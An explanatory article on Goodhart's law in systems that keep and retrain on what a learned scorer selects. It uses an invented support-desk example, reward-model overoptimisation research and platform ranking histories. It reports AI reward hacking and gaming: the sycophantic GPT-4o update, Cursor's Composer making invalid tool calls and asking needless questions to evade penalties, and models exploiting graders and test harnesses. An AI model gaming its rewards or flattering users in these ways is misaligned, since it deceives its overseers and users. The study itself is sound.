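# Goodhart's law in systems that keep and retrain on what a learned score selects

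## A score that decides what a system keeps and learns from

Many AI systems use a trained model, the *scorer*, to decide which material to store or learn from. The scorer gives each document, example or memory a number, and the system keeps the items with high numbers and drops the others. The designers want the kept material to achieve some aim, the *target*, such as correct answers on new tasks. Checking every item against the target is impractical, so the system uses the scorer's number, the *proxy score*, instead. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to become a worse measure of its target once people select on it. When a system trains on what it selects, a badly chosen batch also changes the model that will produce the next batch.

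### The loop

A system of this kind goes round in five steps.

1. Items arrive from outside, or the system produces them itself.
2. The scorer gives each item a proxy score.
3. The system keeps the items above some cut-off (the *kept set*) and discards the rest (the *rejected pile*).
4. The system trains on the kept set, or stores it and retrieves items from it when a new task comes in.
5. The system's changed behaviour shapes the items that turn up next.

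One pass through the steps is a *retraining round* when step 4 involves training. *Selection strength* is how much the set kept in step 3 differs from the original pool, so keeping 1 item in 100 is stronger selection than keeping 1 in 10.

Developers of language models run web text through quality filters before pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. They also have models write their own training examples, keep the best-scoring ones and fine-tune on those, which means training further on a smaller, more specific set. Agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, can keep a memory between tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a design in which one component saves the raw record of each run and another distils it into a store for later retrieval. Ranking systems, such as those that order a news feed, learn from logs of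 what users clicked, and users can only click on what the ranking has already shown them. The loop is loosest for pretraining filters, where step 5 happens only if a model's output gets onto the web and into a later collection of text.

### An invented example

One example runs through all the sections that follow. It is invented, and so are its numbers.

A company has a support assistant, a language model that writes 10,000 case notes a month. Each note records what went wrong for a customer and what fixed it. A scorer rates the notes, and the company keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores and fine-tunes the assistant on them. The target is notes that help solve the next similar case. A senior engineer can test a note by following it on a real case and recording whether it works. This test is the *gold measure*. It is more trusted than the scorer's proxy score but much more expensive, and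 the company uses it only to check notes, not to select them.

One note in a hundred follows a template. It opens with a claim that the root cause is confirmed, lists tidy steps and ends confidently, whether or not anybody found the cause. The scorer rates these notes very high, but they mislead whoever uses them. An item that scores high but does not serve the target is an *exploit*, even if nobody meant it as one. A month's pool contains 100 template notes, and if all of them clear the cut, they make up a tenth of the training data.

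The scorer in the example is a reward model, a language model with an added output that gives a text a single number. Developers train it to predict which of two texts a person will prefer (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). The training data are pairs of texts in which somebody has marked the better one. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $r$ is the score and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability (1Cademy, *Empirical Reward Model Loss Formula using Bradley-Terry Model*).

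### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart advised the Bank of England on monetary economics. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) reviews the approach to monetary control that the British authorities adopted in 1971 and describes the experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Goodhart wrote the paper in 1975 and the 1984 book reprinted it, so both dates are cited. In the 1984 version, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it to control something (quoted in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023).

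The better-known slogan, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is a paraphrase that Gao and colleagues trace to Keith Hoskin in 1996. Goodhart's older sentence, about putting pressure on a regularity, fits the support desk more closely. The regularity is that high-scoring notes were mostly useful among the notes on which the company trained its scorer. The pressure is that the company now keeps only the top tenth.

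Goodhart did not explain the collapse in general terms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways it can happen. In the paper's set-up, a "regulator" cannot observe the goal $G$ directly, only a metric $M$, so it picks a threshold $c$ and admits every state of the world with $M \geq c$, which is step 3 of the loop. A footnote mentions that selection can also work as it does in evolution, where the likely states descend from the states selected a generation earlier, as happens when a system retrains on its kept set. The paper leaves that case aside because it is not necessary for the basic dynamics.

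*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. If a note's score is its true quality plus a random error, the top notes rank highly partly because they are good and partly because the error raised their scores. The system can therefore keep an ordinary note whose phrasing happened to raise its score and drop a better one. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric.

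In *extremal Goodhart*, selection reaches items unlike any for which people had observed the link between score and target. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, the model may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They had seen optimised models give very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. At the support desk, an example would be a six-page note that buries a one-line fix. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to predict because behaviour can change sharply as selection gets stronger.

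*Causal Goodhart* requires an intervention. Suppose good notes often quote lines from the error log because the person who found the fault had read the log. The scorer learns this pattern, and fine-tuning on the kept notes teaches the assistant to quote log lines even in cases nobody has diagnosed. A note with irrelevant log lines and no diagnosis is then kept. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, sorting a fixed set of texts cannot produce causal Goodhart, and a mistaken belief about causes shows up there as a worse regressional or extremal effect. The training in step 4 makes causal Goodhart possible. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any feature that correlates with quality without causing it, and they expect such features to look much like noise in their experiments.

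*Adversarial Goodhart* involves another party with aims of its own. A software vendor might fill its support tickets with phrases that the scorer rewards and add a plug for a paid product. The assistant copies both into its note, and the system keeps the note because of the phrases. The other party could also be the model under training. Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they warned that their findings might not hold for stronger ones. In *Lecture 9* of his course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert reports that models now exploit graders, test harnesses and tools instead of solving the task. It is debatable whether such models have aims of their own, but this looks much like the case that the 2022 experiments left out.

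*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of this taxonomy, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that regressional Goodhart hardly seems to be what the original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart first discussed. These criticisms seem fair, but the categories are still useful for a retraining loop because they differ in what has to happen before the bad note gets in. Noise is present in the first batch, whereas the assistant only starts pasting in log lines after a round of training.

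An exploit can also move from one category to another. The template notes probably begin as an extremal case, because the scorer learned from notes in which a confident tone went with a real diagnosis. Once the assistant has trained on the template notes and starts writing more of them, there is also a causal effect.

### Noise, overfitting and overoptimisation

Not every gap between the proxy score and the gold measure means that selection has become harmful. Take plain noise first. If quality and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, and if both average zero, then a result that Gao and colleagues prove comes down to

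$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

Suppose the noise in the support desk's scores varies as much as the quality of the notes. The fraction is then one half, so a note that scores 2 points above average can be expected to be only 1 point better than average. This is harmless because higher-scoring notes are still better on average. Correcting the scores would shrink each one's distance from the average by the same factor, so the ranking and the notes kept would not change.

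But the effect depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model, score equals goal plus error, and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normally distributed. Some error distributions have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score goes with *lower* quality among the highest-scoring items. The template notes are a crude version of this, since most notes get a roughly fair score and a few get an enormous one they haven't earned.

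*Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the proxy score is still rising while the gold measure falls. In their 2022 experiments on GPT-3-series models, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold measure, in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by sampling many answers and taking the top scorer or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself towards higher scores. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. Under the formula above, normally distributed noise cannot cause such a fall, and Gao and colleagues attributed it mainly to extremal Goodhart.

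This kind of decline is common but not universal. Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated worlds, such as grids and random decision problems. They drew a true reward at random, blended it with a second random reward to make a series of proxies, and optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell once optimisation passed a certain point. That figure depends on how they made the proxies, some nearly identical to the true reward and some far from it, so it is not a failure rate for learned scorers.

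Overfitting is a different fault from overoptimisation, although the symptoms can look similar. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new ones. Lambert points out that the measure is the same for both sets of examples and only the data differ. An overoptimised model gets better at the proxy even on new data, but the proxy no longer tracks the target. Gao and colleagues note that overfitting can count as a special case of Goodhart's law, with performance on a finite sample as the proxy. The distinction is still worth keeping because different checks catch the two faults. If the support desk has its fine-tuned assistant write notes on new cases and runs them through the same scorer, the scores will drop if the assistant has overfitted. They will stay high if it has learned the template, and the problem will be discovered only by an engineer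 working on a real case.

Something close to this happened at OpenAI in April 2025. According to Lambert, who draws on the company's own post-mortem, an update to GPT-4o was trained partly on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this reward signal outweighed the main ones. The updated model would agree with almost anything, including a user's claim to be a god. It did well on offline benchmarks, and users who tried it in a side-by-side test preferred it. Expert testers said the model "felt off", but no pre-release test measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with the user. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and withdrew it three days later.

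## Choosing what the scorer is trained to predict

A scorer learns to predict a *label*, an outcome recorded for each training item, such as whether a user clicked on it. Designers have to pick a label because a broad aim is too vague to rank items by. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that wanting to keep users entertained does not help a platform decide which post to show to which person. The common labels differ in what they miss, how much they cost to collect and how late they arrive.

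| Label | What it misses | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Everything after the click | Almost nothing | Seconds |
| Viewing time | Whether the viewer thinks the time well spent | Almost nothing | Minutes or hours |
| Thumbs-up | Faults the user cannot see, and the views of people who never rate | Almost nothing | Minutes or hours |
| Task success | Side effects, and anything the test does not check | Low if a program can run the test, high if a person must | Seconds for a software test, weeks for a real case |
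| Expert judgement | Mistakes that experts share | Paid time for every item | Days or weeks |

At the support desk, colleagues could give each new case note a thumbs-up on the day the assistant writes it. The company could instead wait for the next similar case and record whether the note solved it, but that might take a month, and for some notes no similar case would ever come. Or an engineer could test the note. If each test takes an hour, testing all 10,000 notes would occupy more than 60 engineers full time.

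Suppose a scorer selects 1,000 notes from a pool of 100 template notes and 9,900 ordinary ones. 90% of readers give the template notes a thumbs-up and 60% give one to ordinary notes, but a template note works on the next case 20% of the time and an ordinary note 50% of the time. A scorer that predicts thumbs-up perfectly keeps all 100 template notes. If thumbs-up ratings are unrelated to which ordinary notes work, 47% of the kept notes will work, compared with 49.7% if the 1,000 were picked at random. That assumption is pessimistic, and a scorer that could also find the better ordinary notes might still do better than random selection. But more training data won't fix the template problem, because the scorer already predicts its label correctly.

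### Clicks, watch time and surveys at YouTube

Over the years, YouTube has used most of the labels in the table. Until March 2012 it recommended videos according to how many clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compares this to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, describes a viewer who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match but clicks on one video after another and finds fans talking about the match. Under the click label, each click counted in that video's favour.

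YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. A team that judged the change by views, the old label, would probably have reversed it. But retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, rose in the long run, according to public evidence collected around a workshop with staff from seven platforms (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*).

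Watch time is also an imperfect measure of value. Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. By 2021, YouTube was asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewing never gets a rating, so YouTube trained a model to predict the missing ratings and checked its predictions against real ratings kept out of training. This check can show how well the model predicts stars, but not whether stars measure value. Goodrow's example of where they don't is that somebody may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, YouTube therefore has human evaluators judge quality, with certified experts for subjects such as health, and trains models to extend their judgements to all videos.

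How long a team waits before measuring the effect of a ranking change can also alter the result. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Cunningham and colleagues report a similar reversal at Facebook, which removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. These terms mainly penalized clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month, the users without them were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, so a one-month test would have favored removing the terms. After two years, those users were less active than others.

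### Facebook's weights for interactions

Facebook tried to choose a label closer to its stated aim. In January 2018 it announced a ranking change that would favour connecting with people over consuming media in isolation (Mosseri, 2018, *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*). The new measure was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes it as a points system that covered likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took into account how the people involved knew each other.

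In January 2018, a like earned 1 point, a reshare 5 and a text comment 15 to 30, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Merril and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that emoji reactions such as "love" and "angry" had counted for five times as much as a like since 2017. Leaving personal relationships aside, ten comments could be worth 150 likes, whether the commenters were thanking the author or quarrelling.

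Time spent on Facebook fell by roughly 5%, according to Fortune's *People spend less time on Facebook after News Feed changes* (2018), and the company said the change would make it stronger. The more serious problem was what the points rewarded. A Facebook employee had warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to an extract of the same investigation in Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’*.

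People who wrote for the feed also adapted to it. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, a summary of press coverage, reports that political parties in the EU, Taiwan and India told Facebook researchers the change had pushed them towards negative messages. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that his staff felt pressure to make "bad content".

By September 2020, Facebook had cut the weights of reactions to between 0 and 2 points. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that after Facebook set the weight of "angry" to zero, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

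Most of this history comes from journalists' reports on leaked documents, and it doesn't separate the effect of the reaction weights from that of the much larger weights on comments. Facebook disputes some of it. A spokeswoman told CNN Business that MSI was not a "sea change" and that the company had tested several versions before launch. But someone asked in an internal note from the time how anybody could choose the weights rigorously in little more than a month.

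The magazine Reason raises a different objection. Users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times, so the extra weight on reactions mostly went to posts that people loved. This is a fair description of the total weight, but a weaker defence of the ranking, because ranking depends on the few posts at the top, and an uncommon signal can still decide which posts those are. At the support desk, for example, template notes are 1% of the pool but 10% of what the company keeps.

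### Audits of Twitter's ranking

Researchers outside Twitter have measured the gap between engagement and what users say they want. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the platform's ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

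The differences below are in standard deviations of the chronological tweets. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24) than the chronological ones. Users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted the ranked *political* tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. So engagement was a weak guide to what users wanted overall, and a misleading one for political tweets.

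Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by what the user said they wanted, and took the top ten. Anger, partisanship and hostility all fell in this simulated feed. However, nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility *towards* the other side stayed about the same. So a survey label can have its own bias. But a pool of 20 tweets, half of them selected for engagement, is a poor test of what a platform could do with millions. The audit also covered a single period, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

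A later audit of X (formerly Twitter) suggests that some kinds of engagement make much better labels than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the personal values of 715 American users with the values expressed in posts. They used rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, and at −0.15 with those in posts that the ranking promoted.

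What people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), yet X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people reply to posts they disagree with and the ranking then shows them more such posts, but they have not tested this causally. Their data on individual behaviour are also limited, with 961 engagement events from 149 people. In a replication, the ranking was slightly aligned with Republicans' values and still misaligned with Democrats'.

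### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up is more deliberate than a click, but people can only rate what they notice. The best-documented case of this problem in a language model is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of the cause. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal from users' ratings, along with changes intended to make better use of memory and fresher data.

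Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Lambert made the stronger claim that the ratings signal outweighed the main ones. OpenAI did not say how much each change contributed, so the case doesn't show that thumbs-up ratings alone would have produced the same model. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier explanation from OpenAI that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

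The pre-release A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model, was poorly suited to catching the fault. It measured thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Most of these are quick reactions, like the new training signal, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on them. OpenAI gave these results more weight than its expert testers' doubts, and later called that decision wrong.

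After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good.

### Learning only from what the system kept

Any label can mislead when it comes from a log of the system's own choices. Nobody can try out a case note that the company has thrown away, so the scorer gets outcomes only for the items it rated highly.

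Outcomes from kept notes can show that the scorer rated a note too high, but not that it wrongly rejected one. Suppose the support desk switches to task success as its label and retrains the scorer on what happened to the kept notes. The template notes do badly, so the scorer learns to mark them down. But the pool also contains 500 one-line notes that would solve the next case 70% of the time, against 50% for the average kept note. The original scorer learned from longer notes and puts none of these above the cut. The log therefore has no outcomes for them, and retraining provides no evidence that the scorer was wrong about them. Swapping them in for 500 average notes would raise the success rate of the kept set from 50% to 60%, but the company would have to test a sample of rejected notes to find this out.

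*Ranking by engagement* (2023) explains that selection can also create a correlation that is absent from the full pool. Suppose half of the notes are polished and half contain a real diagnosis, and the two qualities are unrelated, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the pool. If the company drops only the notes with neither quality, every unpolished note that remains has a diagnosis, but only half of the polished ones do. Polish and diagnosis then have a correlation of −0.5 in the kept set, and someone who saw only those notes might conclude that polish is a bad sign.

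The same problem affects the common finding that highly engaging posts tend to be low quality, because much of the evidence comes from posts that a ranking had already selected. Cunningham and colleagues note this, but participants in their workshop thought there was often enough evidence to infer a real negative link between engagement and quality.

A missing outcome is different from a bad one. A YouTube director interviewed in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* described taking care not to treat disabled comments as evidence that nobody was interested in the video.

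Discarding failures causes another problem when the model being trained can influence what gets discarded. By March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, was retraining its coding model Composer on the reactions of real users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards, trains on them, and tests the new version before releasing it.

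Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, meaning a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. A failed task could earn a negative reward, but a discarded example could not, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by including the invalid calls as negative examples.

A later exploit was harder to tell from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, with no penalty for code it didn't write, so Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward limited it, and the editing rate would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

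The same method also produced gains in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, where 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits are harder to sustain against real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will object, and each exploit then works like a bug report. This is convincing for faults that users notice quickly. But Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and an edit that causes trouble a month later will still look fine then. A misleading case note likewise looks fine at first and causes trouble later.

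### Qualities that the label does not measure

Patching one exploit at a time may not be enough. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that an optimised system will always put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover. Their preprint adapts a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom about workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. It is a theoretical argument with no experiments, and it starts from five axioms:

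1. The quality of an output has several dimensions, $N \geq 2$.
2. The evaluation reduces them to a smaller number, $K < N$.
3. The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
4. The system has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. With $T$ tools, there are at least $T + \alpha T(T-1)/2$ dimensions, where $\alpha$ is the share of tool pairs that interact.

The main result uses the first four. Let $w_i$ be how much the designers care about quality $i$, and $r_i$ the weight it has in the evaluation. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, as opposed to the designers' real aims, drives behaviour. The system then acts as if each quality had the weight

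$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it,} \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Each uncovered quality keeps only the fraction $1-\lambda$ of its true weight, and each covered quality keeps a larger fraction. If extra effort brings diminishing returns, the system moves effort from uncovered qualities to covered ones.

For example, a case note has two qualities, layout and diagnosis, that matter equally ($w = 1$ for both), but the scorer gives layout a weight of 1 and ignores diagnosis. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so the system divides effort in proportion to $\tilde w^2$. With 100 units of effort, the best split is 50 and 50. If $\lambda = 0.5$, layout gets 80 and diagnosis gets 20, yet the total value of the note falls by only about 5%. If $\lambda = 0.9$, the split is 99 to 1 and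 the loss is about 23%. The theorem gives the direction of the distortion, but the size of the distortion depends on numbers that the axioms don't specify.

The axioms fit the support desk reasonably well. Its notes have several qualities, the scorer reduces them to one number, and fine-tuning makes the assistant respond to that number. The limit on effort applies less strictly, because the work of finding a fault can make a note both more accurate and clearer. Wang and Huang accept that such links between qualities weaken the effect, but don't expect them to remove it.

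The second axiom requires only that the evaluation contain fewer numbers than there are qualities, but the proof makes the stronger assumption that some qualities get no weight in the evaluation at all. A single score equal to $\sum_i w_i q_i$, where $q_i$ is the level of quality $i$, satisfies the axiom, yet a system that maximised this score would divide its effort exactly as the designers wanted.

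So the result isn't inevitable for every score that compresses quality into one number. In practice, no label is likely to weight every quality correctly, so some distortion seems very probable. The distortion depends on the label, and designers can investigate it by asking which qualities could get worse without changing the score.

The argument also applies only when writers can redirect their effort. BuzzFeed's staff could write different articles once Facebook changed its ranking, and an assistant can write different notes after fine-tuning. A filter on old web pages, however, can only change which pages a developer keeps.

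The fifth axiom matters for agents with many tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions of quality and 20 tools give at least 210. Wang and Huang conclude that the share an evaluation covers will shrink towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows about as fast as the square of the number of tools. That share counts every dimension as equally important, so checks on the few interactions that do the most damage could be worth more than it suggests.

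### When behaviour and surveys work better together

Despite these faults, platforms have good reasons to use behavioural labels, which are plentiful, cover nearly everybody, and carry real information. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Participants in their workshop also said that more active behaviour, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tends to be worth more for retention than a quick reaction. OpenAI still considers its user ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

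A clear advantage of surveys is that the platform can choose at random whom to ask. By contrast, a few very active users produce much of the engagement data, and people can game it. But survey answers are scarce, and models can predict them poorly. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

The choice of survey questions also matters. According to *Ranking by engagement*, answers to most survey questions correlate strongly with engagement, and people often rate misinformation as "informative". Facebook apparently had more success asking users whether they wanted to see more posts like the one in front of them, which raised retention and many measures of quality.

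Whether a survey adds anything depends on how far its errors differ from those of the behavioural label. Let $b$ be the correlation between a thumbs-up model's scores and the usefulness of case notes, $s$ the same figure for a survey model, and $c$ the correlation between the two models. The best weighted sum of the two has a correlation $R$ with usefulness, where

$$R^2 = \frac{b^2 + s^2 - 2bsc}{1 - c^2}.$$

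With $b = 0.4$ and $s = 0.3$, two uncorrelated models give $R = 0.5$. If scores and usefulness are normally distributed, the notes in the top tenth by combined score are 0.88 standard deviations more useful than average, compared with 0.70 for the thumbs-up model alone. But if the two models correlate at $c = 0.75$, adding the survey model leaves $R$ at 0.4, the same as for the thumbs-up model alone.

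The balance can also differ between kinds of item. Engagement on Twitter was a poor guide mainly for political tweets. Two other platforms at the workshop said they, like Facebook, modified their ranking for civic and health content.

Asking the support desk's readers on the first day whether a note was helpful would probably give the company the same information as the thumbs-up. The company would learn more by randomly selecting people who had used a note on a new case and asking them whether the stated cause turned out to be the real one.

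## Deciding how strongly to select on the score

A scorer's designers have to decide where to put the cut-off. The support desk keeps the top 1,000 of its 10,000 notes, but it could keep 2,000 or 100. A stricter cut-off always raises the average score of the kept notes. Whether it also makes them more useful depends on the kind of errors the scorer makes.

### When the errors are plain noise

Suppose that the usefulness of a note, its *value*, follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score equals the value plus an independent error with the same distribution, so scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. In a normal distribution, the mean of the top fraction $k$ lies $\varphi(z)/k$ standard deviations above the overall mean, where $z$ is the cut-off in standard deviations and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard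 normal curve at that point. For the top 10%, $z$ is 1.28 and $\varphi(z)$ is 0.1755, so the mean score of the kept notes is

$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{0.1755}{0.1} = 2.48.$$

Value and error vary equally, so on average half of a note's score is value. The kept notes have a mean score of 2.48, but their mean value is only 1.24. A perfect scorer would have achieved a mean value of 1.75, so this noisy scorer achieves 71% of the possible gain.

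*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this overstatement to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. The overstatement grows as selection gets stricter. For the top 1% of notes, the mean score is 3.77 and the mean value is 1.88. But mean value also rises with stricter selection, so a company whose scorer made only this kind of error could select as strictly as it liked, as long as it had enough notes left to train on.

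### A few bad notes with very high scores

The next example adds the template notes, which make up 1% of the pool and each have a score of 5 and a value of −1. The other 99% of notes follow the same distributions as before.

| Share kept | Template notes among those kept | Mean score | Mean value | Mean value in a pool without template notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 of 2,000 | 2.16 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
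| 10% | 100 of 1,000 | 2.79 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| 5% | 100 of 500 | 3.43 | 1.02 | 1.46 |
| 2% | 100 of 200 | 4.38 | 0.44 | 1.71 |
| 1% | 98 of 100 | 5.01 | −0.93 | 1.88 |

In the 10% row, for example, all 100 template notes pass, along with the best 900 of the 9,900 ordinary notes. Those 900 have a mean value of 1.273, so the mean value of the kept set is (900 × 1.273 − 100) / 1,000, or 1.05.

The mean value eventually falls because a stricter cut-off removes only ordinary notes until very few notes are left. The remaining ordinary notes are better, but the share of template notes rises from 10% to 20% and then to 50%. Dropping the lowest-scoring note raises the mean value only if that note is worth less than the average kept note. An ordinary note at the cut-off is worth half its score on average. At the 10% cut-off, this is 0.94, slightly below the kept notes' mean of 1.05, so tightening still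 helps. At the 5% cut-off, it is 1.23 and the mean is 1.02, so tightening further would discard notes that are better than average. The mean value peaks at 1.06, at a cut-off of about 7.6%.

The mean score rises all the way down the table. A team that looked only at scores would choose the 1% cut-off, which is far worse than picking notes at random.

Many systems select with *best-of-n sampling* instead of a cut-off. The model writes $n$ answers to the same request, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for this and some related methods, true value either keeps moving in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the *hacking threshold*.

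The theorem is too strong as stated, because it covers any bounded, non-negative measure of value. About 2 ordinary notes in 10,000 score above 5. If the assistant wrote 400 versions of a note, the top scorer would be a template note 91% of the time, but with 20,000 versions it would be one of the rare, excellent ordinary notes 98% of the time. So value rises, falls and then rises again as the number of versions grows. Shifting and capping the values to meet the theorem's conditions does not change this. For best-of-n, a single turning point does follow if the average value of notes rises and falls at most once as their scores increase. Although no company would write 20,000 versions of a case note, the example shows that it is risky to guess the whole curve from two or three measurements.

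### How the tails of the error distribution matter

The template notes are a lump of identical errors, each overstating the value by 6 points. A scorer can also make large errors of many different sizes, and then the effect of strict selection depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Formally, an error $X$ is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0,$$

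which means that the chance of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Distributions without this property, such as the normal, are light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* about keeping everything that scores above a cut-off when error and value are independent. The first applies when the errors meet a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of value. As the cut-off rises, the mean value of the kept set then returns to the average of the whole pool, so extreme selection is no better than picking at random. The second applies when the tail of the error shrinks faster than any exponential and value has no upper limit. The mean value of the kept set then grows without limit as the cut-off rises.

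The difference comes from how a note most likely gets a very high score. When errors are light-tailed, the note's value and error are probably both fairly high, but when errors are heavy-tailed, its value is probably unremarkable and its error enormous.

Whether errors are independent of value matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Among the template notes, large errors go with low value, which is how the kept set can become worse than the pool. Kwa and colleagues give a subtler example. Value is standard normal. Middling notes, with values between −1 and 1, get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other notes get exact scores. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value, yet the very highest scores come almost entirely from middling notes. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the mean value at 0. It should be 1, because the best of the middling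 notes need the smallest errors to pass, but they are still right that light tails alone don't guarantee that value keeps growing.

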